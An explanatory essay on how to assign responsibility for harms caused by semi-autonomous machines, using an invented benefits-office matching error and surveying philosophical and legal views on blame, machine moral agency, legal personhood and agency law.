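# Assigning responsibility for wrong decisions by semi-autonomous machines

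## What a finding of responsibility has to settle

A semi-autonomous machine is a system that makes or carries out some decisions itself while people set its task, supervise it or can override it. Examples include a car that steers itself while a driver supervises and software that picks out benefit claims for a caseworker to stop. When such a machine's wrong decision harms someone, a court, an accident investigator, an ombudsman or an employer has to work out who answers for the harm. The usual candidates are the engineers who built and sold the system, the operator who supervised or used it, and the deploying agency, meaning the public body or company that chose to use it and set the conditions of use. Philosophers have argued about how to choose among them since at least the 1980s. Much of the argument is about the word "responsible", which people use to mean several different things.

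An invented case helps separate them. A city benefits office uses software that checks claimants' declared income against payroll records. The software confuses two women who share a name and a date of birth, credits one with the other's wages, and flags her for undeclared income. The caseworker who handles the flag has four minutes per file. Her screen shows a risk score of 91 out of 100 but not the payroll record behind it, and she approves the flag. Until the previous autumn, a second caseworker had reopened every flagged file before the office stopped a payment. Managers dropped that step to save money, although staff had told them the second reviewers were catching false matches. The engineers knew from testing that the software sometimes merged people like this, and they mentioned it in an appendix to the manual. The claimant loses nine weeks of rent money before anyone looks at the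 payroll record.

### Five meanings of "responsible"

Causal responsibility is how far a party's act or omission contributed to the outcome, regardless of fault. Lauwaert and Oimann, in *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies*, imagine a careful scientist who gets a fly in her eye, stumbles, and breaks a tube of poison that kills her colleagues. She caused the deaths, but nobody would condemn her for them. If she had dropped the tube on purpose, she would be to blame, though her causal role would be almost the same. In the benefits case, all three parties are plausible causes. The agency's part is the hardest to establish because it depends on whether a second reviewer would have caught this mistake.

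Role responsibility consists of the duties that come with a position. The scientist has to check her tubes for cracks whether or not one ever breaks. In *Moral Responsibility and the Problem of Many Hands*, reviewed in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, Ibo van de Poel, Lambèr Royakkers and Sjoerd Zwart call this forward-looking responsibility and contrast it with the backward-looking kinds that arise once something has gone wrong. A finding of responsibility is backward-looking, but whoever makes it has to judge people's conduct against their duties, and in many organisations nobody wrote those duties down.

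Someone is blameworthy if they contributed to a harm with enough knowledge and control and without excuse. The older version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* sets out the philosopher Joel Feinberg's three parts of fault: the act caused the harm; the act made harm inappropriately likely, through intention or negligence; and the harm that happened was of the sort that the act made likely. Cutting the second review made wrongful stoppages more likely, and the claimant suffered a wrongful stoppage. If a clerk had instead tripped over boxes left behind by the departing reviewers, the cut would still have been a cause of her injury, but the injury would not have been the sort of harm that made the cut a bad idea.

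Liability is a legal duty to pay, repair or be punished, and it does not always require fault. Suppose benefits law requires the office to restore wrongly stopped payments no matter who made the mistake, and never holds individual caseworkers liable. Suppose also that the engineers' contract excludes damages. Then the office pays the full amount, even if a caseworker or the engineers were to blame.

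The sense of responsibility that findings most often omit is the duty to give an account. The political scientist Mark Bovens treats this duty as a relation between an actor and a forum. The actor has an enforceable obligation to explain and justify its conduct to the forum, answer questions and possibly face sanctions. In *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society*, Cooper, Laufer and colleagues (2022) draw on Bovens to say that anyone setting up such a relation must specify who is accountable, for what, to whom, and under which circumstances.

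Kiener argues in *AI and Responsibility* that a person who did nothing wrong still owes an account of a harm if they caused it and had an obligation to guard against harm of that type. In Kiener's example, a lorry driver runs over a child through no negligence of his own. The parents may ask him what happened and whether he took care, and he must answer. He can escape blame by showing that he took care, whereas under strict liability care makes no difference. Other philosophers disagree. David Shoemaker ties answerability to the quality of a person's judgment, and he holds that the driver is not answerable for the accident because it reflects no judgment of the driver's. Kiener concedes that the argument is an inference to the best explanation, not a conclusive proof. There is a good practical case for the wider duty, because nobody can tell who is faultless until people have explained themselves.

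On the facts of the invented case, the three parties come out as follows.

| Sense | Engineers | Operator | Deploying agency |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cause | Their matching rule confused the two women | Her approval stopped the payment | Contributed, if a second reviewer would have caught the error |
| Role | Test the rule and warn buyers plainly | Check each flag before approving it | Give operators the time and records to check |
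| Blameworthiness | Some, for leaving a known fault in an appendix | Little, since she could not see the record | Most, since managers had heard the warning |
| Liability | None, under the contract | None | Restores the payments |
| Account | How the rule works and what testing found | Why she approved | Why it cut the review |

The caseworker is closest to the harm but deserves the least blame for it. "She approved it" describes what she did (the first row), and reading it as a finding of fault (the third row) confuses the two.

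### Three conditions for blame, and how software strains them

Merel Noorman's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2012) lists three conditions that most accounts of moral responsibility share. The person must be causally connected to the outcome, which usually means that she had some control over it. She must know, and be able to consider, the possible consequences of her actions. And she must be free to choose how she acts.

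Software makes the causal condition harder to establish because it separates conduct from its consequences. The designers of an automated decision system decide in advance how it will treat people they will rarely see, and the effects may appear years later. Users then apply the system to purposes its designers never planned for. As a result, a failure can seldom be traced to one error, and the investigation usually leads to designers, testers, managers, sellers, users and sometimes the regulators who approved the product.

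As for knowledge, most users see only a small part of what a computer does. Noorman gives the example of judges in several American states who consulted risk scores for parole and sentencing. A 2016 investigation found that they did not fully understand how the algorithm calculated the probabilities, partly because it was proprietary. Such ignorance excuses a person only if she could not reasonably have known better, and what counts as reasonable changes over time. Noorman also describes a programmer who released an experimental "worm", a piece of code that copies itself, which spread much faster than he had expected. Worms were new then, and it was an open question whether he had been negligent, but nobody would accept the excuse today. A fair investigator judges engineers and operators by what people in their position could have known when they acted. She also asks who caused their ignorance,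 since the caseworker, for example, did not choose a screen that hid the payroll record.

The freedom condition is harder to meet because organisations often automate to limit what their staff can do. Bovens and his colleague Stavros Zouridis described in 2002 how public bodies that issue benefits, student loans and speeding fines had moved discretion from "street-level bureaucrats", the officials who meet the public, to "system-level bureaucrats", the managers and computer experts who turn policy into algorithms. Responsibility for the decisions moved with that discretion. Still, technology rarely removes choice altogether. An alcohol lock stops a car from starting until the driver passes a breath test, but some drivers beat early versions by keeping an air pump in the car. The benefits caseworker could have refused to approve a flag that she had no means of checking. How far to excuse her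 depends partly on how much she would have risked by refusing and whether anyone had told her she was allowed to.

### Delegation and two kinds of autonomy

Delegation means giving a person or system the authority to decide or act on one's behalf within limits. The benefits office delegated twice. It let the software choose which files to flag and the caseworker decide whether to act on a flag. When managers removed the second review, they increased the software's share of the decision, although its code stayed the same.

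In their 1992 work on computing and responsibility, Batya Friedman and Peter Kahn distinguished open-loop systems, which recommend an action that a person may or may not follow, from closed-loop systems, which make decisions and act on them without human oversight. Most semi-autonomous machines fall somewhere between the two, and a machine's design can mislead people about how much oversight it gets in practice. The benefits software is designed as an open-loop system, but it operates almost as a closed-loop one because reviewers have four minutes per file and no record to inspect.

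The philosopher John Ladd warned in 1989 of the illusion that, when computers take over work people used to answer for, we have "delegated" or "abdicated" our decisions and made the computer responsible for the results. According to the older Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, the illusion is strongest with closed-loop systems. But handing over a task is itself a decision, and the people who made it can be asked to defend it and can also revoke it.

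The word "autonomous" adds to the confusion because it has two meanings. Engineers call a robot autonomous when it can perform complex tasks in unpredictable surroundings for long periods without a human in the loop. Philosophers call a person autonomous when she acts on thoughts and motives that are authentically her own and can control her behaviour, which is why it makes sense to blame her. A machine can be highly autonomous in the engineers' sense without being at all autonomous in the philosophers' sense. So describing a product as "fully autonomous" in a brochure doesn't establish who is responsible for what it does.

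### Many hands and the other barriers

The problem of many hands is the difficulty of finding a responsible person when many people each contributed a part. The phrase goes back to *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* (1980), in which the political theorist Dennis Thompson examined decisions to which many officials contribute in many ways. Thompson rejected the two usual responses, holding the superior responsible based on rank or holding the whole group responsible, because both distort the idea of responsibility. Thompson preferred to ask whether each official's conduct helped cause the outcome and was voluntary.

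Writers since then have used the phrase for two situations. In the definition that Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews quotes from van de Poel and colleagues, a group can reasonably be held morally responsible for an outcome, but no individual in it can. Lauwaert and Oimann instead describe a problem of evidence. Their example is the *Herald of Free Enterprise*, a ferry that capsized off Zeebrugge in 1987 with the loss of nearly 200 lives. A crew member had gone to sleep and left the doors open, nobody had checked them, and the designers had left out lights. In their view, several people were morally responsible, but it was hard to work out who was responsible for what and to what extent. They distinguish this from a responsibility gap, in which no one is responsible.

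A shortage of evidence calls for more investigation, but if no individual was responsible, only the organisation can be held to account. Most software failures look at first like a shortage of evidence, and it seems wise to treat them that way until the inquiry is finished. Investigators found it hard to blame any single person for the failures of the Therac-25, a radiotherapy machine that massively overdosed six patients in the 1980s, yet Noorman notes in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy that many of those involved could have acted differently.

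Blame need not add up to a hundred per cent, so finding another culprit need not reduce the blame on the others. *Responsibility as an Obstacle to Good Policy* gives the example of two assassins who independently shoot a mayor. Either bullet would have killed her, and each assassin is fully responsible for her death. Likewise, the engineers' appendix does not excuse the managers who cut the second review. People tend to treat blame as a fixed quantity, which makes the problem of many hands look worse than it is. Damages do behave like a fixed sum, since somebody has to pay each pound of the bill, and some formulas for causal influence also divide an outcome into shares.

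Many hands is also the first of four barriers to accountability that the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum described in 1996. She worried that computerisation would produce more and more harms that nobody would answer for. In 2022, Cooper and colleagues, including Nissenbaum, revisited the list to see how it applies to machine learning, in which software derives its rules from data.

Nissenbaum found the problem of many hands at four levels. No one person in a company makes all the development decisions; separate teams write separate modules and borrow others' code; finished systems depend on other systems; and hardware may fail as well as software. As a result, the person at fault is often not the one whose act led directly to the harm. Machine learning adds more stages. One group frames the problem and picks the data, another trains the model, others test and monitor it, and the whole system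 may build on a general-purpose model that another company trained. Cooper and colleagues still regard tracing a harm through these stages as a technical challenge that people can meet, and they recommend audits at each stage rather than a single audit at the end.

The second barrier is that programmers speak of bugs as a natural hazard of any large system, which implies that nobody is at fault. But as tools improve, an error that was once excusable can become negligent because a standard test would now catch it. Statistical software makes it more plausible to call an error unavoidable, because even a good model makes some mistakes.

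Blaming the computer is the third. Nissenbaum compared it to blaming a shooting on the bullet, which plays an active part in the death but has no intentions. The modern version can sound more respectable. Cooper and colleagues imagine tumour-detection software that its engineers show to be 94 per cent accurate. When it misses a cancer, the engineers can reply that it is performing as promised, as if the remaining 6 per cent were a property of nature and not the result of people's choices. If that defence fails for a particular patient, they can call the miss a bug, and if someone objects to that, they can go back to citing the error rate.

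Nissenbaum called the fourth barrier ownership without liability. Software companies claim strong property rights in their products but use licences and terms of service to disclaim responsibility for what the products do. Cooper and colleagues add that suppliers invoke trade secrets to keep independent auditors out, and that manufacturers blame users, sometimes for misunderstanding an unclear interface. In the benefits case, the engineers' contract is such a barrier. It can protect them from having to pay, but it doesn't affect whether they should have put the warning on the first page.

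Nissenbaum's list comes from philosophical analysis and a few cases, so an investigator cannot use it to estimate how often each barrier arises. It is more useful as a set of excuses to test. Nissenbaum advised presuming that someone is responsible until careful inquiry shows that the malfunction was nobody's fault.

Whoever makes a finding has to say first which sense of "responsible" it concerns, and should ask every party for an account early, because the answers supply much of the evidence. The remaining questions build on one another:

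1. Can the machine itself bear any responsibility, or only people and organisations?
2. Who delegated which decisions to the software, within what limits, and who could override it?
3. Who knew of the danger or should have known, and who was free to act otherwise?
4. How far did each party's act or omission contribute to the harm?
5. Who has a legal duty to pay, repair or face punishment?

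## Deciding whether the machine itself can be responsible

The software in the benefits case helped cause the claimant's loss, but philosophers disagree about whether a machine could ever be to blame. If it could, an investigator would have a fourth candidate to consider besides the engineers, the operator and the deploying agency. Those who say that no machine can be to blame give different reasons, only some of which would no longer apply if machines changed in particular ways.

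### Johnson's argument from intention

Deborah Johnson (2006), in *Computer systems*, argues that computers are moral entities but not moral agents. She starts from philosophers' usual distinction between action and mere behaviour. All behaviour has causes, but only an action also has reasons. A sneeze has only a cause, but a person who opens a window also has a reason, such as finding the room stuffy and wanting air.

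Johnson lists five conditions for an action. The agent has internal mental states, such as beliefs and desires, and one of them is an "intending to act". The agent does something outwardly. The internal states cause what the agent does. The behaviour has an effect, and the effect falls on someone it can help or harm. Computers easily meet the last four, since a signal from a computer can turn off a life-support machine. In Johnson's view they fail the first. Her argument runs as follows:

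1. Only a being that acts, as opposed to merely behaving, can be a moral agent.
2. A being acts only if its mental states cause its behaviour, and one of those states must be an intending to act.
3. An intending to act arises from the being's freedom.
4. Computers have no mental states, and even if some of their states counted as mental, none would be an intending that arose from freedom.
5. So computers are not moral agents.

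If blame fits only moral agents, it follows that no computer deserves blame.

Most of the argument depends on the idea of an intending. Johnson imagines two men, John and Jack, with identical beliefs and desires about a woman called Mary. Each has a gun within reach, but only John shoots. The difference, she says, is that John freely formed an intending to act. She admits that this freedom is somewhat mysterious but thinks morality makes no sense without it.

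One objection is that some computers are also unpredictable. Neural networks, for example, learn to behave in ways that their programmers did not specify and cannot follow. Johnson replies that we cannot know whether this unpredictability resembles human freedom in the respect that matters. That is a fair reason for doubt, but it doesn't support her stronger conclusion that computers can never be moral agents. We can't rule out that a machine has the mysterious element if we can't say what that element is. Anyone who thinks human choices can be free even though they are fully caused will also ask what else the machine lacks.

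The other half of Johnson's thesis, that computers are moral entities, is easier to accept and more useful to an investigator. Suppose soldiers bury a landmine, and years later a child steps on it and dies. Nobody meant to kill that child, and neither the mine's designers nor the soldiers were there when it exploded. But the designers had made it to explode under enough weight, and the soldiers had chosen where to put it. Johnson concludes that designer, artefact and user all belong in the moral evaluation. Similarly, someone investigating the benefits office should study the matching rule as a record of what the engineers decided, without asking whether the rule is guilty.

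### Arguments from feeling, manipulation and punishment

In *Moral zombies*, Carissa Véliz (2021) argues that algorithms cannot be morally responsible because they are not conscious. A moral zombie is an imaginary creature that behaves exactly as a moral agent would but does not feel anything, including pain, pleasure or guilt. Véliz thinks algorithms are a limited version of moral zombies. A robot might offer to carry a stranger's shopping, but it would be following an instruction, since it does not know what aching arms feel like and has no wish to relieve them. To be responsible, one must be able to respond to moral reasons, and for Véliz a reason is something one cares about. Her argument therefore depends on the premise that only beings that can feel pleasure and pain can value anything.

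A critic could say that acting like a moral agent is all it takes to be one. Véliz answers that a machine follows proxies for moral reasons, and proxies fail in unfamiliar cases. A robot told never to make people cry would refuse to vaccinate children. Its programmer could add an exception for vaccines, but other unlisted cases would turn up. This shows that machines which follow rules will make moral mistakes, but not that the capacity to feel would prevent them. Véliz also points to psychopaths, who may be highly intelligent but lack guilt and sympathy and so, she says, cannot appreciate morality. They are good evidence that intelligence is not enough for moral agency. But psychopaths do feel pain and pleasure, so they are weaker evidence that machines fall short because they cannot feel.

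Hakli and Mäkelä (2016), in *Robots, Autonomy, and Responsibility*, noticed a weakness in arguments that robots can't be responsible because they lack some capacity. Engineers can reply that they will build that capacity into the next model. So Hakli and Mäkelä suppose that a robot has all the relevant capacities, including consciousness, emotions and the ability to reflect on its own values. They argue that it still might not be responsible, because of how it got those capacities.

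Hakli and Mäkelä borrow an example from the philosopher Alfred Mele. Ann works twelve hours a day at philosophy and loves it. Her colleague Beth is just as talented, but after years of reflection she has chosen a broader life. Their dean wants Beth to be like Ann and secretly hires brainwashers, who erase Beth's values and install a copy of Ann's. Beth now works as Ann does and, when she thinks about it, fully approves. Mele holds that Ann is autonomous and Beth is not, although their minds match in every relevant respect. Hakli and Mäkelä put robots in Beth's position, since engineers gave them their values. A robot that learns is in the same position, because to learn anything it needs an objective, such as a reward function (a formula that scores its behaviour), which it did not choose and cannot get rid of.

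This argument assumes that values undermine responsibility when others have installed them and the agent cannot shed them. People might seem to be in the same position, because genes and upbringing shape their values. Hakli and Mäkelä reply that the kind of influence matters. They describe a soldier's son who absorbs his tyrannical father's values and becomes a mercenary, but after a crisis is able to shed nearly all of them and becomes a peace activist. But people also have drives they cannot shed, such as the aversion to pain, and Hakli and Mäkelä say that the source of the compulsion need not be an agent. If so, natural selection could compel a person just as an engineer compels a robot, and the argument would excuse people too. It would be safer to limit the argument to values that somebody installed for their own purposes, which is what makes the dean's conduct so disturbing.

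The remaining argument is that blaming a machine is pointless. Lauwaert and Oimann hold that it makes sense to call someone responsible only if other people's reactions can affect them. They consider this condition necessary but not sufficient, since nobody holds a dog responsible for tipping over a vase with its tail, even though it feels pain and pleasure. Véliz similarly calls locking a robot in a cell "mere staging", because losing freedom punishes only a being that values it.

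The premise that blame fits only those it can affect can be read in two ways. If "affect" means "hurt", the argument depends on machines having no feelings, as Véliz's does. If it means "change the behaviour of", the premise gives no reason to exclude machines, because engineers routinely change a system's behaviour by retraining it. But retraining a machine is hardly more of a punishment than adjusting a car's brakes. Lauwaert and Oimann add that moral practices change. In the eighteenth century, opponents of women's rights argued that if women had rights, animals would have to have them too, which they thought absurd. That history is a good reason not to reject machine responsibility just because it seems absurd, but it isn't evidence that machines can be responsible.

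### The case for machine moral agency

Luciano Floridi and J.W. Sanders set out to avoid the question of minds altogether. Floridi and Sanders (2004), in *On the Morality of Artificial Agents*, describe what they call "mind-less morality", in which something can be a moral agent without free will, mental states or responsibility. They propose three criteria for an agent:

- Interactivity: it responds to a stimulus by changing its state.
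- Autonomy: it can change its state without a stimulus.
- Adaptability: it can change the rules by which it changes state.

Whether a system meets the criteria depends on the "level of abstraction", meaning the set of features an observer chooses to look at. Suppose the benefits office bought a new version of its software that ran its own checks every night and adjusted its matching rule based on past results. A caseworker who saw only the flags would see a system that met all three criteria. A programmer reading the code might see a fixed procedure for making adjustments, and no adaptability. Morality then works as a threshold on what the observer can measure. If the threshold were one wrongful stoppage per thousand flags, the software would be morally good if it stayed within that limit and evil if it exceeded it.

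Floridi and Sanders can allow this because they separate accountability from responsibility. As Véliz quotes them, an agent is accountable for a good or evil action if it is the source, but is responsible only if it also has the right intentional states. They accuse their opponents of confusing two tasks, identifying a moral agent and evaluating it. The distinction is attractive because it lets people say that a system did something wrong, and withdraw or repair it, without first settling whether it is conscious. It also covers animals and organisations, which can do good and harm whether or not they have minds like ours.

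Véliz objects that identifying someone as a moral agent is the same as treating them as a proper target of praise and blame. She seems to be right about the ordinary meaning of the words, but Floridi and Sanders could give up the word "moral" and keep most of what they want. What they call accountability is close to causal responsibility plus a standard for judging the result. It differs from both blameworthiness and the duty to give an account that Bovens describes. So an investigator can accept their whole theory without having any reason to blame a machine.

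Sullins (2006), in *When Is a Robot a Moral Agent?*, also argues that a robot can be a moral agent without being a person. Sullins requires, among other things, that the robot be significantly autonomous from its programmers and operators, and that people can explain its behaviour only by ascribing to it some "intention" to do good or harm. This reintroduces intention, but as something observers attribute to make sense of behaviour. Johnson would not accept this substitute, because she thinks that talk of a computer's mental states is metaphorical and that stretching the word "mental" to cover them only blurs what moral agency is.

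### The comparison with corporations

The strongest argument on this side comes from the philosopher Christian List, because it starts from the fact that courts and the public already blame companies. In *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence*, List (2021) defines an intentional agent as anything that represents how things are, represents how it would like them to be, and acts on the two together. Economists and political scientists explain what firms and states do by treating them as agents of this sort, and List thinks that if our best explanations need these agents, we have provisional grounds for believing they are real. Robots and software can meet the same definition. He suggests that a corporation is a kind of artificial intelligence that runs on people instead of electronics.

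Being an intentional agent is not enough for responsibility, as animals show. List gives three conditions for being "fit to be held responsible":

- Moral agency: the entity can judge which of its choices are right or wrong and respond appropriately to those judgements.
- Knowledge: it has the information it needs to make those judgements, or reasonable access to it.
- Control: it has the control it needs to choose between its options.

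List's conditions for responsibility do not include consciousness. A well-run company can meet them, since it may have an ethics committee and a compliance department, and can give reasons when outsiders challenge its conduct. List sees no obstacle in principle to a machine meeting them too, although he wrote in 2021 that existing systems might not.

Blaming only the people involved may leave some of the responsibility unassigned. List returns to the *Herald of Free Enterprise* and follows the philosopher Philip Pettit, who thinks this happened there. The inquiry found sloppiness throughout the ferry company, but nobody was legally responsible to a degree that seemed adequate. Treating the company itself as responsible might have closed the gap. An autonomous machine may do harm even when everyone involved has been careful. List compares its designers to parents, who do much to shape their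 children but do not usually answer for what the children do as adults.

He avoids arguing that a machine must be responsible because somebody has to be. A hurricane can do enormous damage without any person being to blame, and that doesn't make the hurricane responsible. The gap only gives us a reason to check whether the machine meets the conditions for responsibility.

Some legal scholars have compared artificial intelligence to corporations. In *Corporate Responsibility and Artificial Intelligence*, Bhargava and Velasquez (2019) quote Gabriel Hallevy's claim that it would be unreasonable to exclude artificial intelligence from criminal law, since the law already covers corporations and artificial intelligence simulates human attributes better than an abstract company does. They also quote Samir Chopra and Laurence White, who observe that corporations take the punishment of other corporations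 very seriously.

That observation points to a weakness in the comparison, because punishment works on corporations through the people in them. A fine costs shareholders money and worries the company's managers, as well as managers elsewhere who read about it. The benefits software has no people in it to be worried by a penalty. A similar doubt applies to reasoning, since a company may be able to respond to moral arguments only because its members can. List replies that the entity need only respond at its own level, however it manages to do so. That may answer the doubt about reasoning, but it doesn't resolve the problem with punishment.

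Hakli and Mäkelä reject the premise of the comparison with corporations. They think it is unfair to hold a group responsible in its own right, because its members design it to serve their purposes and control what it does. They concede that this reasoning does not fully apply to robots, which can run without continuous human control, so they need the separate argument about manipulation. The comparison therefore cannot persuade someone who doubts that corporations are to blame, but it is a serious argument for those who already blame companies in their own right and not as shorthand for their directors.

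### Whether the arguments depend on machines being simple

Much of this literature was written when the typical example was a chess program or a spam filter. Systems in 2026 plan and carry out long tasks, and some run for long periods, remember past interactions and adapt to them. A case against machine responsibility based on how little machines can do would now be hard to defend.

Johnson imagines a program that searches the internet for vulnerable computers, infects them, and learns which methods work best, until neither its designer nor its user knows exactly how it operates. She says this doesn't change who is responsible, because the program learns as its designer programmed it to learn, and people who release something they don't understand are taking a risk. *Ethics of Designing Artificial Agents* (2008), a reply to Floridi and Sanders, also raises the question of whether a designer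 could cease to be responsible for what software does if it rewrites its own program. Johnson's answer is convincing about the people, but her premise about the machine concerns freedom, so better planning would make no difference to the machine's responsibility unless planning is part of freedom.

Hakli and Mäkelä assume the most sophisticated robot imaginable, so their argument doesn't depend on the machine being simple. The argument from punishment doesn't either, if being affected by punishment means being hurt by it.

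Newer systems weaken several of Véliz's supporting examples, which describe simpler machines, but not her central premise, which is about feeling. A system can become a much better planner without coming to feel anything. She writes that nobody can persuade an algorithm with good reasons, and that an algorithm cannot assess the goal its makers set for it. Conversational systems now change course when a user gives them reasons, and they refuse some tasks on ethical grounds. Véliz could answer that these systems still care about nothing and are only following more elaborate proxies, but then her examples would no longer support the premise about feeling, and she would have to defend it without them. She accepts that she cannot prove that algorithms feel nothing, just as she cannot prove it of rocks, and she puts the burden of proof on anyone who says that algorithms do feel.

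Technical progress matters most on List's view. He treats fitness for responsibility as an empirical question about each system, so a machine would qualify if it could judge its options morally, act reliably on those judgements, and had enough knowledge and control. Fluent discussion of ethics would not be sufficient evidence, because the system must also act on its moral judgements. The software in the benefits case does not qualify, because it cannot consider whether stopping someone's rent money would be wrong.

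### Legal persons without moral agency

A legislature can make a machine liable without first settling whether the machine has a mind. Legal personhood lets an entity hold legal rights and duties, so that it can own property, make contracts and be a party to a lawsuit. It doesn't require a mind. In 2017 New Zealand made the Whanganui River a legal person, partly in recognition of the local Māori people's relationship to it as an ancestor, without claiming that the river is conscious.

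In the same year, a European Parliament report on robotics recommended that the European Commission explore a special legal status for robots in the long run. As List quotes the report, the most sophisticated autonomous robots might become "electronic persons responsible for making good any damage they may cause". The proposal was about who pays for damage, and the quoted wording does not imply that the robot would deserve to pay.

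Joanna Bryson, Mihailis Diamantis and Thomas Grant objected that electronic persons would shield the people behind them. If the company that built the benefits software registered it as an electronic person and gave it only a few thousand pounds, claimants could win their cases and still collect almost nothing, while the company kept its profits. Véliz raises a similar moral worry that if people blame algorithms, those who designed, commissioned and audited them will escape blame and have less reason to be careful next time.

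To address the danger, List would let regulators license an autonomous system for high-stakes settings only if it is fit to be held responsible or its legal representatives take on full responsibility, backed by assets, guarantees or insurance. Where neither is realistic, he suggests strict liability, under which owners or operators pay for harm even if they were not at fault. *Autonomous Artificial Intelligence and Liability*, a published comment on List, objects that requiring "moral" machines is too onerous, given the technical difficulties and the other ways to check a system's quality. It adds that transferring liability can plausibly fill a responsibility gap only where there is an independent justification for holding the group responsible. This second objection matters for blame because an insurer does not become blameworthy for a harm by agreeing to pay for it.

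In *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood*, Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025) describe personhood as a bundle of rights and duties that societies confer to solve practical problems. They want to set aside the question of what machines really are. A society can also confer some of these rights and duties without the others. It could make a machine subject to sanctions without giving it a vote, or let it enter contracts without deciding that it is conscious.

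Leibo and colleagues take their main example from maritime law. A ship can do great harm while its owner is abroad or hidden behind a chain of shell companies, so the law lets a claimant sue the ship itself. If the owner doesn't come to court and satisfy the claim, the authorities can seize the ship and sell it. Leibo and colleagues imagine an AI agent that earns enough to pay for its own servers and keeps running after its owner has died. If it then harms someone, a court could seize its operating funds or "arrest" its software. For this to work, the agent needs an address, such as an entry in a register or a cryptographic identity, so that people can find it and enforce judgments against it.

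The ship is a helpful precedent only up to a point, because a ship is valuable and can't be in two places at once, while an AI agent may own very little and may have another copy running elsewhere. The proposal is most convincing for machines whose owners can't be found. The worry that it would shield owners is most serious when the owner is solvent and wants to avoid liability. A law could deal with both cases by adding the machine's liability to its owner's, never replacing it.

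### What the investigator does under each view

If Johnson, Véliz or Hakli and Mäkelä are right, a finding should not assign even part of the blame to the software. In *Moral Responsibility of Robots and Hybrid Agents* (2019), Hakli and Mäkelä consider whether a person and a machine could form a "hybrid agent" whose artificial part carries some of the responsibility. They reply that if robots cannot be moral agents, they cannot be partially responsible either. A report on the benefits office could therefore not attribute a third of the blame to "system error". It would have to connect the error to something that a person or organisation did or failed to do, or else say that nobody was to blame for that part. The investigator also could not transfer the software's supposed share to the caseworker, because blame is not a fixed total that must be divided up.

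Someone who prefers Floridi and Sanders's view can record that the software was the source of a wrong and had an unacceptable error rate, and can recommend that the office correct or withdraw it. The inquiry into the people involved still goes ahead unchanged.

On List's view, the investigator tests the machine against the three conditions. If it fails, as the benefits software does, she asks whether the people involved knowingly and willingly operated the system, authorised its use, or designed it. They could still be responsible even if the machine passed, because they have their own duties, such as taking proper care before they put a system into use. List also endorses a proposal by Alan Winfield and Marina Jirotka for an "ethical black box", a recorder that would store a machine's sensor readings and internal states so that investigators could reconstruct its decisions. This record would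 be just as useful to an investigator who thought that machines could never be to blame.

The investigator checks liability separately, by finding out whether the applicable law gives the machine any legal status. If it does, the investigator also finds out what assets or insurance could pay a claim against the machine and whether its owner remains liable too. If it doesn't, a claimant has to claim against the people and organisations that made, deployed or used the machine.

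## Tracing who delegated what to the software

Software acts only because people have given it a task and the means to carry it out. An investigator can therefore trace a wrong decision back to the people who chose the software's goal, set its limits and gave it access to whatever it used. Philosophers and lawyers have compared this delegation to one person acting for another, as a stockbroker acts for a client. The comparison helps an investigator decide whom to question, but it fails if she treats the software as another person in the chain of delegation.

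### Machines that act for other people

Deborah Johnson argued in 2006 that computers are not moral agents, but later defended a more limited kind of moral agency for them. *Computers as Surrogate Agents* (Johnson and Powers, 2009) compares programs to surrogate agents, people such as stockbrokers and lawyers whose job is to pursue a client's interests instead of their own. A client authorises the surrogate to do a range of things, gives her information and expects her to stay within certain constraints. People do much the same when they put a program to work, and in this respect a program resembles a surrogate whether or not it is intelligent or conscious.

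The differences between a broker and a program are more useful to an investigator. A client can sue a broker who is careless or exceeds her authority, so Johnson and Powers suggest developing standards of diligence and authority for programs too, perhaps before the programs go into use. A broker often has to keep her own information up to date, whereas a program's information depends on its design and on the people it serves. In the invented benefits case, managers would expect a human clerk who found two women with the same name and date of birth to look for something that told them apart. When software did the matching, that duty belonged to the engineers who wrote the matching rule and to the office that relied on it, not to the software.

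Nyholm's *Attributing Agency to Automated Systems* (2017) looks more closely at supervision. An automated car pursues a goal, follows traffic rules and defers to a person who can stop it or take over, but it cannot defend what it did or answer criticism. Nyholm compares it to a small child who rakes leaves because a parent told him to. The child does most of the work, but the parent chose the task and supervises. He also imagines an adult who gets a child to rob a bank and supervises while the child holds the gun. The adult is responsible for the robbery, and Nyholm thinks people who start, supervise and manage a machine are likewise responsible for what it does. Like Johnson, he doesn't accept a machine's unpredictability as an excuse for people who knowingly took the risk of using it.

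Often several people supervise the same machine. A car's owner chooses the destination, while the manufacturer monitors the car and updates its software, and so determines how it gets there. Nyholm does not try to settle which of them is more responsible, but he suggests what to ask:

- Who is supervising and controlling the machine?
- Who can start it, stop it or take over?
- Whose preferences does its behaviour follow?
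- Who is in the best position to see what it is doing?
- Who understands roughly how it works?

He adds that ownership and people's roles also matter.

These questions can identify someone who supervises in name only. When a Tesla in "autopilot" mode hit a truck in May 2016, killing the man inside, the company said the customer was "always in control and responsible". Nyholm accepts that reasoning for a driver who is actively supervising and would take over if necessary. It is a factual question whether a particular driver could have taken over, or whether a caseworker with four minutes per file could have caught a false match.

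Köhler (2020), in *Instrumental Robots*, agrees that such machines act under supervision but denies that they collaborate with their supervisors. When two people go for a walk together, each intends that they both go, and each knows that the other intends this too. A car needs no such intention to take its owner home. Köhler thinks that people use these machines as instruments, much as the police use dogs. A trainer who sells dogs has to prepare them well enough for the job, make sure that buyers can control them and warn buyers of the risks. The handler has to protect bystanders. Engineers control a machine's design far more closely than a trainer controls a dog, so Köhler holds them to stricter standards.

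Köhler's account is more useful for making a finding, because it doesn't depend on whether software can share an intention and it sets out duties by which people can be judged. The engineers who put their warning about merged records in an appendix fell short of its standards. An investigator would still ask Nyholm's questions, since Köhler says they are the ones to ask when something goes wrong with any instrument.

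### How agency law binds a principal

Common-law courts have long had rules for deciding when one person is legally responsible for what another does on her behalf. In legal terms, the person who acts is the agent and the other is the principal. Software companies call some programs "agents" too, but they mean only that the program can carry out tasks. The American Law Institute's *Restatement of the Law, Third, Agency* (2006), an influential summary of American law, defines agency as a relationship in which the principal agrees that the agent will act on her behalf and under her control, and the agent agrees to do so.

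A principal must have the right to control what its agent does. Paying for an activity and hoping to benefit from it is not enough. DeMott, in *Agency Law in Cyberspace*, describes a lawsuit by a woman who was accused of owning looted paintings in a message on a website. She also sued the site's sponsor, which had given the site's operator $8,000. The judges all agreed that the sponsor was not the operator's principal, because it had no right to control what the site published.

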